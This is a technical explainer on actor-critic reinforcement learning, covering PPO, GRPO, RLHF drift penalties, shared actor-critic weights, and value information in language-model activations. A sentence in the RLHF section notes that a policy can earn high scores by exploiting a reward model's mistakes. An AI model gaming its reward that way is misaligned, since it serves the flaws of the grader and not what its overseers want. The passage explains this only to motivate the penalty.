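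Later work mostly supports the view that better critics produce better policies. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, periodically made randomly altered copies of the critic and kept the one with the lowest error on a batch of collected data. They report more accurate gradient estimates and higher returns. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that a well-trained critic is the key reason PPO outperforms the plain policy gradient. In one of its experiments, PPO processed each batch of data without splitting it, so the critic got fewer training steps. The critic's errors grew and the policy did worse. However, the policy also got fewer training steps, so the critic's errors may not explain the whole drop.

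Language models allow a more direct check, because researchers can restart the policy from any point in a partial answer and count how often it succeeds. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this 256 times for each reasoning step in solutions to math problems. Their PPO critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in their targets, which usually suggests a well-trained critic. But for the largest model, no more than about 65% of the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the measured success rate. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps and found that, for most of training, the critic gave the highest value to the best one barely more often than chance.

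When λ is small, the actor's update depends on the critic for this comparison between nearby alternatives. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) applied a similar test to PPO in a trading game whose best strategy is known from mathematics. It gives the critic's wrong ranking of nearby actions as a plausible cause of PPO's weak performance in one version of the game.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then removed the critic and estimated each value by averaging the results of nine new continuations. The resulting policies beat standard PPO's on both math datasets. The policy network had the same inputs in both cases, and only the quality of the multipliers differed.

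### Critics that supply a direction

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) use the critic in another way. Both are for continuous actions, such as wheel speeds. Their critic, $Q_\phi(o, a)$, takes an observation and an action and predicts the return. DDPG's actor outputs a single action, $\mu_\theta(o)$, instead of a list of probabilities. As Marchesini and Amato describe it, the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to make $Q_\phi(o, \mu_\theta(o))$ as large as possible on average. By the chain rule, the gradient for one observation is

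$$\nabla_\theta\, Q_\phi(o, \mu_\theta(o)) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(o)\; \nabla_a Q_\phi(o, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(o)}.$$

The last factor is the slope of the critic's prediction with respect to the action. Suppose a version of the trash robot sets its left and right wheel speeds to (0.5, 0.5), and the critic's slope there is (0.4, −0.2). The update then raises the left speed and lowers the right, so the robot will veer further to the right next time. An advantage of 0.3 for the same speeds would only show that they did better than predicted. The algorithm would have to try other speeds to find out which change would help.

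SAC does the same with a policy that stays random. It computes each sampled action from the actor's output and separate noise, so the slope can pass through the action to the actor's weights. It also adds a bonus that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable.

In methods like DDPG, the actor's update contains more information than one number per action, but is less directly connected to reward. The logged rewards train the critic and don't appear in DDPG's formula for the actor's update, which uses only observations and the critic. DDPG updates the actor with the derivative of the critic's prediction with respect to the action, not the derivative of the reward itself.

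A critic can predict returns fairly well and still have the wrong slope, just as a wavy line can stay close to a straight one but slope differently. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) therefore modifies temporal-difference learning to estimate the slope directly. Schulman and colleagues expected $Q_\phi$ critics to suffer from bias similar to that of λ = 0, which had worked very poorly for them. They acknowledged that other groups had made such methods work with careful tuning, though on problems with fewer dimensions.

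None of this gives the actor an extra input. When a DDPG or SAC policy chooses an action, its network takes in the observation and nothing from the critic.

### Critics that know more than the actor

Since only the training algorithm uses the critic, a designer can give the critic information that the actor lacks, which is called *asymmetric actor-critic*. A simulated robot's critic might get the exact position of every object from the simulator, while the actor gets only the camera image. The trash robot's critic could use an overhead camera in the training room. The robot could later work in other rooms because its actor never used that camera.

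In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) went further and gave the critic rewards as input, though never the reward for the answer it is evaluating. Their policy is a language model that writes eight answers to each math problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. These marks are the rewards. When the critic evaluates a partial answer, it also receives two of the other answers with their marks, one right and one wrong if possible. The actor gets only the problem and what it has written so far. (They call the critic's extra input "privileged" and use "asymmetric" for a critic that is smaller than the actor.)

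The extra input doesn't bias the policy gradient when the critic serves as a baseline. The other answers don't depend on which word the actor picks next, so the usual proof that a baseline's contribution averages to zero still applies. The extra input also made the critic's predictions much better. Near the end of an answer, the new critic gave a higher value to a successful attempt than to an unsuccessful one about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary PPO critic.

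The policies improved as well. The smaller of two models averaged 50.3% accuracy on five sets of competition problems, compared with 43.5% under ordinary PPO. When Liang and colleagues kept the two extra answers but removed the marks, accuracy fell to 44.1%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on giving the critic reward information that the policy never received as input.

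## What the policy reads in PPO, from games to language models

Plain actor-critic methods use each batch of logged episodes for one update and then need a new batch, which is wasteful if the trash robot takes a day to collect one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates from the same batch. For these updates, PPO runs the policy network again on the logged observations after the rewards have come in, so this is where reward would most likely enter the network if it did so in any standard algorithm.

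### One iteration of PPO

Suppose that eight copies of the trash robot work in parallel and each takes 500 steps, so that one batch contains 4,000 steps. An iteration then goes as follows:

1. All eight robots act with the same frozen weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
2. At each step, the training computer stores the camera image, the action, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to this action, and the reward. It also runs the critic on each image and stores the value.
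3. Once the batch is complete, the training algorithm computes the advantages, usually with GAE. It also computes a target for the critic. In the version that Moon, Lee and Song (2022) describe in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the target is the advantage plus the stored value.
4. The algorithm divides the 4,000 steps into small portions and makes one update per portion. It goes through the whole batch several times, and each pass is an *epoch*.
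5. It deletes the batch and returns to step 1 with the new weights.

With ten epochs, the policy network processes every image eleven times, once to choose an action and ten times for the updates. The input is the same image each time. Because the weights have changed in the meantime, the logged action gets a slightly different probability, and the algorithm divides it by the old one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

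The updates to the policy then increase the average, over the logged steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. At the first update the ratio is 1 for every step, and the gradient is $\hat{A}_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, the same as in an ordinary actor-critic method. The critic still has its own squared-error loss.

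This table shows where each item in the batch goes.

| Stored quantity | Policy's forward pass | Policy's loss | Critic's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| observation | yes | yes | yes |
| action | no | yes | no |
| old log-probability of the action | no | yes | no |
| reward | no | through the advantage | through the target |
| critic's old value | no | through the advantage | through the target |
| end-of-episode marker | no | through the advantage | through the target |
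| advantage | no | yes | through the target |
| critic's target | no | no | yes |

The policy network takes only the observation as input, both when the robot acts and when the algorithm updates the weights. The algorithm applies the advantage only after the network has produced its probabilities.

If the actor and critic share layers, the two losses can affect the same weights. In that case, Schulman and colleagues combine the losses into one formula, with an optional bonus for less predictable policies. They kept the networks separate in their simulated-robot experiments, but Moon and colleagues note that shared layers are common when the observations are images.

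### What the clip removes

Without the clip, the algorithm could keep pushing the same probabilities further using a single batch. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The clipped version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no clip or other restraint averaged −0.39, mainly because it ended up far worse than the initial random policy on one task.

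In the earlier three-step episode, the action "drive forward" had an advantage of 0.39. Suppose the policy gave this action a probability of 0.40 when the robot took it, and a few updates have since raised this to 0.52. The ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.39 = 0.507, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.39 = 0.468. The minimum is the clipped term, a product of two constants. Changing the weights slightly would not change it, so this sample contributes no gradient. The probability of driving forward may still change, because updates for the other steps alter the same weights.

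The clip stops only updates that would move the probability too far in the direction the advantage favors. If other updates had lowered the probability to 0.28, the ratio would be 0.7 and the two terms would be 0.273 and 0.312. The minimum would be the unclipped term, so the sample would still push the probability back up. For an action with a negative advantage, the sample contributes no gradient when the ratio is below 0.8 but keeps its gradient however high the ratio gets.

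Once a sample has dropped out of the gradient, the size of its advantage no longer matters. At a ratio of 1.3, advantages of 0.39 and 39 would both contribute nothing.

### Language models as policies

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, its observation is the prompt plus the tokens it has written so far, and its action is the next token. Each action therefore becomes part of the next observation, which isn't true of the trash robot. The reward isn't added to the text this way.

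In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Its score then replaces the button press. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The score exists only after the last token, so it can't inform any action in the episode.

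The grader's score is only part of the reward. A policy that optimizes hard against a reward model may find answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. To limit this, the training algorithm keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and penalizes the policy for drifting away from it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, gives the standard formula for PPO, in which the reward for token *t* is

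$$r_t = s_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the grader's score, usually 0 for every token but the last, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, used β = 0.05 in some of its runs. With that β, a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model receives a penalty of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token with a lower probability under the policy than under the reference model receives a small bonus instead. In an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the reward model gives a summary a score of 4.5. The algorithm assigns that score to the end-of-text marker, and the rewards for all the other tokens are drift penalties.

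The log contains a reward for every token, and the training code calculates most of these rewards from the policy's own probabilities. The code doesn't add the results to the text that the policy reads.

### A critic that starts as a copy of the grader

PPO for language models also needs a critic. InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* also initialized their critics this way. All of InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion, so at that size the critic was a separate and much smaller network. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes the other common choice, starting the critic from the same language model as the policy and giving it a new output layer that produces a single number.

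The earlier argument about two trash robots with identical logs assumed that their critics started out the same, which may not hold when each critic is initialized from a reward model. Suppose that two reward models give the same score to every answer sampled in training but would score other answers differently. They are different networks, so critics copied from them will probably give different values to partial answers. The advantages will then differ, and so will the policies. The scores a reward model would have given to unsampled answers can therefore influence the update, although this influence still reaches the policy only as one multiplier per token.

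### Replacing the critic with a group average

For mathematics and programming, the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy's input doesn't include the grader's result unless the set-up adds it to the text, as when a coding agent runs the tests itself and gets their output.

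*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now one of the most widely used algorithms for this kind of training. It gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. Usually only the last token receives a score, which also makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

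GRPO instead has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer *i* gets the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, so a mistaken step in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that corrected it. The rest is close to PPO, with the same ratio and clip. The drift penalty is now a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward.

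In its main experiment, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made one update per batch. The ratio is always 1 at the first update, so clipping had no effect. Apart from the drift penalty, the method was REINFORCE with an average as its baseline and a rescaled reward. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### What happens to the scale of the reward

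The table applies the GRPO formula to groups of four answers.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| −3, −7, −7, −3 | −5 | 2 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(In the last two rows the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0.)

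A training run that gives a reward of 10 for each correct answer will therefore produce the same weights as a run that gives 1, if the random draws are the same and we ignore rounding. No one could tell from the finished network which of the two rewards it had been trained on, or even whether the rewards had been positive, since in the third row the better answers earned −3. If a model always succeeds or always fails at a question, its rewards don't affect the update. The update depends on the pattern of rewards within a group. For example, one correct answer out of four gets an advantage of 1.73, while two correct answers out of four get 1 each.

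This depends on whether the drift penalty is part of the reward. If it is, as in PPO for language models, multiplying the grader's scores by ten makes the penalty count for a tenth as much relative to them, and the policy will drift further. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, avoids this because it normalizes the scores but not the penalty.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The first two rows then give advantages of ±0.5 and ±5, so the scale of the rewards affects the gradient. Multiplying every reward by ten may still change the weight updates little, because popular optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes) such as AdamW make the step largely independent of the gradient's size, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Differences between tasks would still matter. If the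 reward were 10 for programming questions and 1 for math questions, programming would dominate a mixed batch under Dr. GRPO but not under GRPO.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts GRPO with PPO, which it describes as relying on absolute rewards through a learned critic. That is accurate for what the critic has to predict, but it overstates the difference for the policy. Wei and colleagues, for instance, also normalize PPO's advantages over each batch, so the factor of ten cancels in PPO too once the critic has adjusted to the larger rewards.

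### Which published recipes use a critic

According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, performed well without one. They cite memory use, simplicity and doubts about how well critics predict. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the critic removes one of three full sets of weights, leaving only the policy and the reference model. DeepSeek had already used GRPO for an earlier general-purpose model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. *S³-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching in several steps, also uses a method without a critic.

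Group averages can slow training, because the policy must answer each question many times and the training algorithm has to wait for the slowest answer. The wait can be especially long for *agents*, language models that work on a task through many rounds of actions such as running programs, since some attempts take far longer than others. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) samples one attempt per task and centers the rewards across different tasks, without a critic or groups.

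Other researchers have gone back to critics. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) also sample one attempt per task but train a critic to supply the baseline. They report that their method, SAO, was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, earlier GLM models used GRPO, and Z.ai switched because it had divided long attempts into pieces that were hard to average. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques used for GLM-5.3 as well.

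SAO's critic does not share weights with the policy. In the math experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model, both networks start from the same fine-tuned model and then train separately. The critic gets two updates for each policy update, and its attention layers (which relate tokens to one another) stay frozen. Hou and colleagues don't say whether all these details carried over to GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters.

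On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, their model solved 29.8% with SAO and 27.0% with a stabilized version of GRPO. Both used batches of 128 attempts, and SAO's lead may well shrink or vanish at larger batch sizes. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO usually did better with small batches, where noise is the main problem, and GRPO tended to catch up as the batches grew. When they trained agents to work in a computer terminal, PPO's lead had disappeared at 2,048 attempts per update, although they had only one training run per setting. They also found that critics were worth their extra computation mainly when the total budget was small.

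A third approach takes the baseline from the policy itself. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) fit a linear *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the expected reward for a question from the policy's activations and its uncertainty about the tokens it wrote. The probe was competitive with a separate critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate. The training algorithm samples two answers per question, and the probe predicts each answer's baseline from the other answer, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer being evaluated.

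The probe's success shows that reward can be predicted from a policy's activations. But like the trash robot's activation near the bin, they may track something correlated with reward, in this case how hard the question is. Information also flows from the policy to the probe, and fitting the probe changes only the probe's coefficients, not the policy's weights. Training a critic that shares layers with the policy, by contrast, changes those layers.

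| Recipe | Source of the baseline | Critic | Weights shared with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | value network that starts as the reward model | yes | no |
| *DeepSeekMath*, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | other answers to the same question | none | – |
| *FlashREINFORCE* | rewards on other tasks | none | – |
| Choi and colleagues | probe on the policy's activations | linear probe only | reads the policy's layers but doesn't train them |
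| Hou and colleagues | value network that starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model | yes | no |

Researchers are still working on better critics. *Start Classifying* (2026), for example, trains the critic by classification instead of fitting a single number, and does not change the policy's objective.

The table omits the most widely used commercial models. OpenAI described InstructGPT's critic in 2022, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether they train their current flagship models with a critic, or whether any such critic shares weights with the policy. Wei and colleagues describe a move away from critics in open-source work, which may not apply to these companies. It is also an inference from standard practice that these companies' policies receive no reward as input, since the full training set-ups are not public.

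## Whether shared actor-critic weights pass reward information to the policy

InstructGPT and SAO keep the critic separate from the policy, but many agents that learn from images share layers between the two. A reader commenting on Ringer's post argued that such sharing is common and that the critic passes on gradients learned from the reward, so "for most practical purposes" the actor gets all the information it needs about the reward.

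Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, called sharing weights between the actor and critic the standard practice for image-based tasks. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, noted that sharing is often unnecessary when the observations are simpler.

### The combined loss

In a network of this kind, the observation goes through a stack of common layers, the *shared trunk*, which turns it into a list of numbers *z*. Two small output layers, called *heads*, take *z* as their input. One head computes the action probabilities, and the other computes the predicted return. For a single logged step, the training algorithm tries to reduce the combined loss

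$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,\big(V(o_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the negative of PPO's clipped objective, $\hat{G}_t$ is the critic's target, and the *value coefficient* *c* sets how much the critic's error counts. If η stands for the trunk's weights, the gradient on the trunk at the first update of an iteration is

$$\nabla_\eta L = -\hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\eta \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) \;+\; 2c\,\big(V(o_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)\, \nabla_\eta V(o_t),$$

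and the algorithm moves η a small step in the opposite direction. The reward still enters only through $\hat{A}_t$ and $\hat{G}_t$.

The actor's head receives gradients only from the advantage term, the critic's head only from the error term, and the shared trunk from both. The policy uses the trunk to compute its probabilities, so the critic can fairly be said to pass reward-derived gradients to the actor.

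Sharing weights doesn't make reward an input to the policy, because the trunk and the actor's head together still compute $\pi(a \mid o)$. Reward affects the policy's updates, but it already did so through the advantage. The network also doesn't learn from the gradients how its rewards are produced, since the algorithm still computes those gradients from the log.

Sharing weights most affects whether the policy gets information that predicts reward. The critic's head is often a single linear layer, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*. To predict returns well, the trunk has to produce features that make this sum accurate. The critic's error directly trains the trunk to do this, while the advantage term does not. The actor's head receives the same features and may or may not use them.

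### A network with one shared unit

The smallest possible trunk is a single unit with one weight, *z* = *wx*. Suppose that *x* = 1 and *w* = 1. The critic's head predicts a return of 0.5*z*, which is 0.5, and the target is 1. With a value coefficient of 0.5, the derivative of the critic's part of the loss with respect to *w* is

$$0.5 \times 2 \times (0.5 - 1) \times 0.5 = -0.25.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* rises from 1 to 1.025.

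Suppose also that the policy has two actions, "grab" and "wait", and that the actor's head gives "grab" a logit of 2*z* and "wait" a logit of 0. The change in *w* raises the probability of grabbing from about 0.881 to 0.886. If the actor's head gives "grab" a logit of −2*z* instead, the same change lowers the probability of grabbing from about 0.119 to 0.114. The critic's part of the loss doesn't contain the action, so the probability shifts this way whether the robot grabbed or waited.

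In a real update, the policy loss changes *w* too. If the robot grabbed and the return was 1, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows the probability of grabbing after one update, with both heads held fixed.

| Logit for "grab" | Before | Critic's loss only | Policy loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*z* | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.883 | 0.888 |
| −2*z* | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.133 |

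In the first row, the two losses happen to move *w* in the same direction, and the critic's loss moves it about twice as far. In the second row, the policy loss makes the successful action more probable, and the critic's loss cancels part of that increase.

The critic's loss can change the policy even when neither action is better. Suppose that grabbing and waiting both always lead to a return of 1, and that "grab" has the logit 2*z*. When the robot grabs, which happens 88% of the time, the policy loss raises *w* by 0.012. When it waits, the policy loss lowers *w* by 0.088. These changes average to zero because both actions give the same return. But the critic's loss raises *w* by 0.025 whichever action the robot takes, so grabbing becomes more probable until the critic predicts the return correctly.

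Reward can therefore also affect the policy's behavior through the critic's updates to the shared weights. But the proof that the average policy-gradient update points toward more reward doesn't cover these updates. Whether they make an action more or less likely depends on how the policy and value heads happen to use the shared features.

### What critics taught agents in video games

Cobbe and colleagues developed phasic policy gradient (PPG) to reduce this kind of interference, and tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. PPG alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains the policy and the critic as separate networks, usually for 32 rounds of data collection. In the auxiliary phase, it trains the policy network to predict returns through an extra head, which serves only to improve the layers beneath it. A penalty keeps the action probabilities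 close to what they were before this phase.

PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. It did worse when the auxiliary phases were too frequent, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that each phase interferes somewhat with the policy. The separation also let them train the policy and the critic for different numbers of epochs. PPO with shared layers worked best with three epochs per batch, while a single epoch was almost always enough for PPG's policy. This suggests that PPO's extra epochs had mainly benefited the critic.

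Cobbe and colleagues tried PPO with fully separate policy and critic networks and found that sharing was critical on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus describe the separate version as drastically worse, with no sign of progress on many of the games. They attribute this to the sparse, noisy gradients from the policy's own objective, which make it hard to learn from images, while the critic's loss provides denser and less noisy gradients. These results are the best evidence for the argument that shared weights pass reward information to the policy, because the policy seems to have depended on the critic's gradients to learn useful features at all.

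A programmer can share layers between the actor and the critic and still control when, or whether, the critic's gradients reach them. One variant of PPG uses a single network and *detaches* the critic's gradient during the policy phase, so the critic's head still takes the trunk's output as input, but its errors don't change the trunk. During the auxiliary phase, the code lets the gradient through again. This variant performed almost as well as the version with two networks.

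The critic's gradients can also make the policy learn the wrong things. In Ninja, one of the Procgen games, the agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels that open with equivalent scenes, one against a black background and the other against blue. In both, the agent should move right. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Cobbe and colleagues used on these games, the correct values at the start are about 9.76 and 9.51.

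The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can get both values right only by memorizing which background belongs to which level. In a shared network, the policy also receives features that track the background, and these may mislead it on a new level.

Raileanu and Fergus's remedy, DAAC, uses a separate critic and trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of returns. The advantage of moving right should be similar in both levels, whatever their length. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy's features so that another network cannot use them to predict which of two observations came earlier in an episode. The table gives average scores after training on 200 levels of each game, scaled so that PPO's score is 100.

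| Method | What the policy network learns to predict | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | returns, at every update | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | returns, in occasional phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | advantages, without information about order | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the levels it had trained on, and DAAC and IDAAC did best on new ones, as one would expect if predicting returns encourages memorization. The differences on new levels were not large compared with the variation between runs, which was about 6 points.

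DAAC differs from PPO in several ways, so Raileanu and Fergus also tested intermediate versions on four games. One version kept the separate critic but had the policy network predict returns. Another used a single network that predicted advantages in addition to the critic's usual output. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels. This suggests that neither a better critic nor advantage prediction alone explains DAAC's results, and that training the policy's layers to predict returns does some harm.

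Their other evidence is weaker. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and the agents with the largest critic errors did best on new levels. They take this as a sign that a shared network has to trade accurate value predictions against a general policy. But training on more levels makes returns harder to memorize and gives the policy more varied experience, so the same pattern could appear even if sharing did no harm.

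In Ninja, then, some of the information that the critic's gradients passed to the policy was about the background color. This counts as information about reward only because the color helped to predict returns on 200 particular levels.

### Value information after separating the networks

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that separating PPO's actor and critic networks increased the actor's information about reward. If that information came from shared weights, separation should have reduced it.

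They trained PPO, PPG and a close variant of PPG, each with shared and with separate layers. Their main experiments used all 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels, and they also tested simulated robots with distracting videos in the background. After training, they ran the agents, sampled 4,096 steps, and recorded the numbers *z* that the layers below each head produced. They then estimated the *mutual information* between *z* and four quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

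The measure for the return is $I(Z;V)$, where *V* is the discounted reward the agent went on to earn, not the critic's prediction of it. The table shows how each measure changed from the shared network for PPO on Procgen.

| What *z* gives information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the return from this step on | +37% | +41% |
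| which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The two networks specialized. The critic's layers kept more information about the level and how one moment leads to the next, and the actor's layers kept more about actions. The actor also lost some information about the level, which fits Raileanu and Fergus's account of overfitting. But the actor's information about the return rose by 37%, even though the critic's errors no longer changed the actor's weights.

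Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations, both based on the fact that a separate critic still influences the actor through the advantages. Training on the advantages might lead the actor to extract the same information as the critic. Alternatively, the advantages might change where the policy goes, so that its observations contain more information about the return. The trash robot, for example, might learn to approach the bin from an angle that keeps the bin in view, so each image would show more clearly how close the robot was to success.

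To distinguish these explanations, they also measured $I(O;V)$, the information about the return in the observations themselves. With fixed weights, the actor computes *z* from the observation alone, so *z* can never contain more of this information than the observation does:

$$I(Z;V) \le I(O;V).$$

If the advantages had taught the actor to extract more, the share of $I(O;V)$ it extracts should have risen. That share was 89.3% with shared layers and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But $I(O;V)$, the information the observations contain about the return, had risen. If it rose from 1.00 unit to 1.36, an actor that extracts about 90% in both cases would have roughly 37% more information than before.

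The researchers also added a training objective to the critic that groups observations by how similar their values are. In most cases this increased the value information in the observations, and again the fraction that the PPO actor extracted did not change significantly. They conclude that this appears to rule out direct transfer from the critic, at least in PPO. PPG and its variant couldn't provide the same test, because those methods deliberately train the policy's layers to predict returns.

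I(O;V) is hard to estimate for images, and the standard errors on the two percentages were 2 and 4 points, so a small transfer could have gone undetected. Garcin and colleagues attribute the richer observations to the critic's influence on the policy, but this explanation is less certain than the finding that the observations were richer. The agents with separate networks also scored higher, and playing better may be enough to lead an agent to more informative situations.

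The comparison changed the number of training epochs as well as the weight sharing. The shared network trained for three epochs on each batch, while the separate actor trained for one and the separate critic for nine. This difference may also explain why separating PPO's networks helped here but failed for Cobbe and colleagues, whose results suggest that a critic needs many more epochs than a policy.

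The experiments help explain how Cobbe and colleagues could succeed with value prediction despite Raileanu and Fergus's warnings about it. PPG's auxiliary phase uses data from 32 rounds at once. When Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in this phase, performance and the actor's value information rose only when the batches were large and varied. The increase in information about particular levels came mainly from the additional updates. Garcin and colleagues suggest that predicting returns helps the policy when the data are varied enough for it to learn something that holds on every level.

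A policy's activations can contain a lot of information about future reward, as the reader thought, but shared weights aren't necessary for this and may not even increase it. Training can change how much of the information in an observation the network extracts, but by the inequality above, it can't add information about the current reward that the observation lacks. If the person with the button tossed a coin over each can to decide whether to press, sharing weights wouldn't let the robot's trunk predict the outcome.

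### Language models that predict their own success

Language models give another reason to doubt that value information has to come from a critic. A policy that chooses well already has to distinguish better actions from worse ones. In an idealized kind of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{Q^*(o,a) - V^*(o)}{\tau},$$

where τ sets how random the policy should be, and $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include the bonus for randomness. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use this formula to motivate a search for value information inside language models, though they don't claim that it proves any exists.

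Under the softmax formula, a policy's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another, but not how much return to expect. With τ = 1, a policy with action values of 2 and 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and so does a policy with values of 12 and 11.

Xu and colleagues therefore looked at the activations directly. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from a model's activations whether the model's final answer would be correct. Correctness stands in for the reward here. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and it predicted about as well with less than 1% of them left. Xu and colleagues call these remaining activations "value neurons", although each is just one number in a layer's output.

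Xu and colleagues found such neurons in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Two of the Qwen models, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, came from the same 7-billion-parameter base model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They don't report whether either training run used a critic, though the name PPO-Zero suggests that its run did.

Results from the base model make this question less important. A probe trained on the base model found many of the same neurons, even though that model had not yet gone through either training run. With sets of 100 neurons, the reported overlap would mean that the base model shared about 45 with each trained model, compared with about one expected by chance. The two trained models shared slightly fewer with each other than with the base model. Much of the structure that the probes found therefore existed before either run, so it could not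 have come from a critic used in the later training.

Before the model has written anything, the probe's predictions are only moderately accurate. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it would fail, both from a set of competition problems called MATH500, the probe scored the first higher about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking problems by the length of the question did nearly as well in one of the four models and better in another. Some of this value information may therefore only reflect how hard the question looks, which was also a possible explanation for Choi and colleagues' probe. When the probe was applied at the end of an answer, on another set of problems, the figure was mostly above 80%.

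To test whether the neurons affect the model's accuracy, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model. The table shows accuracy before and after this change in layer 2.

| Test | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
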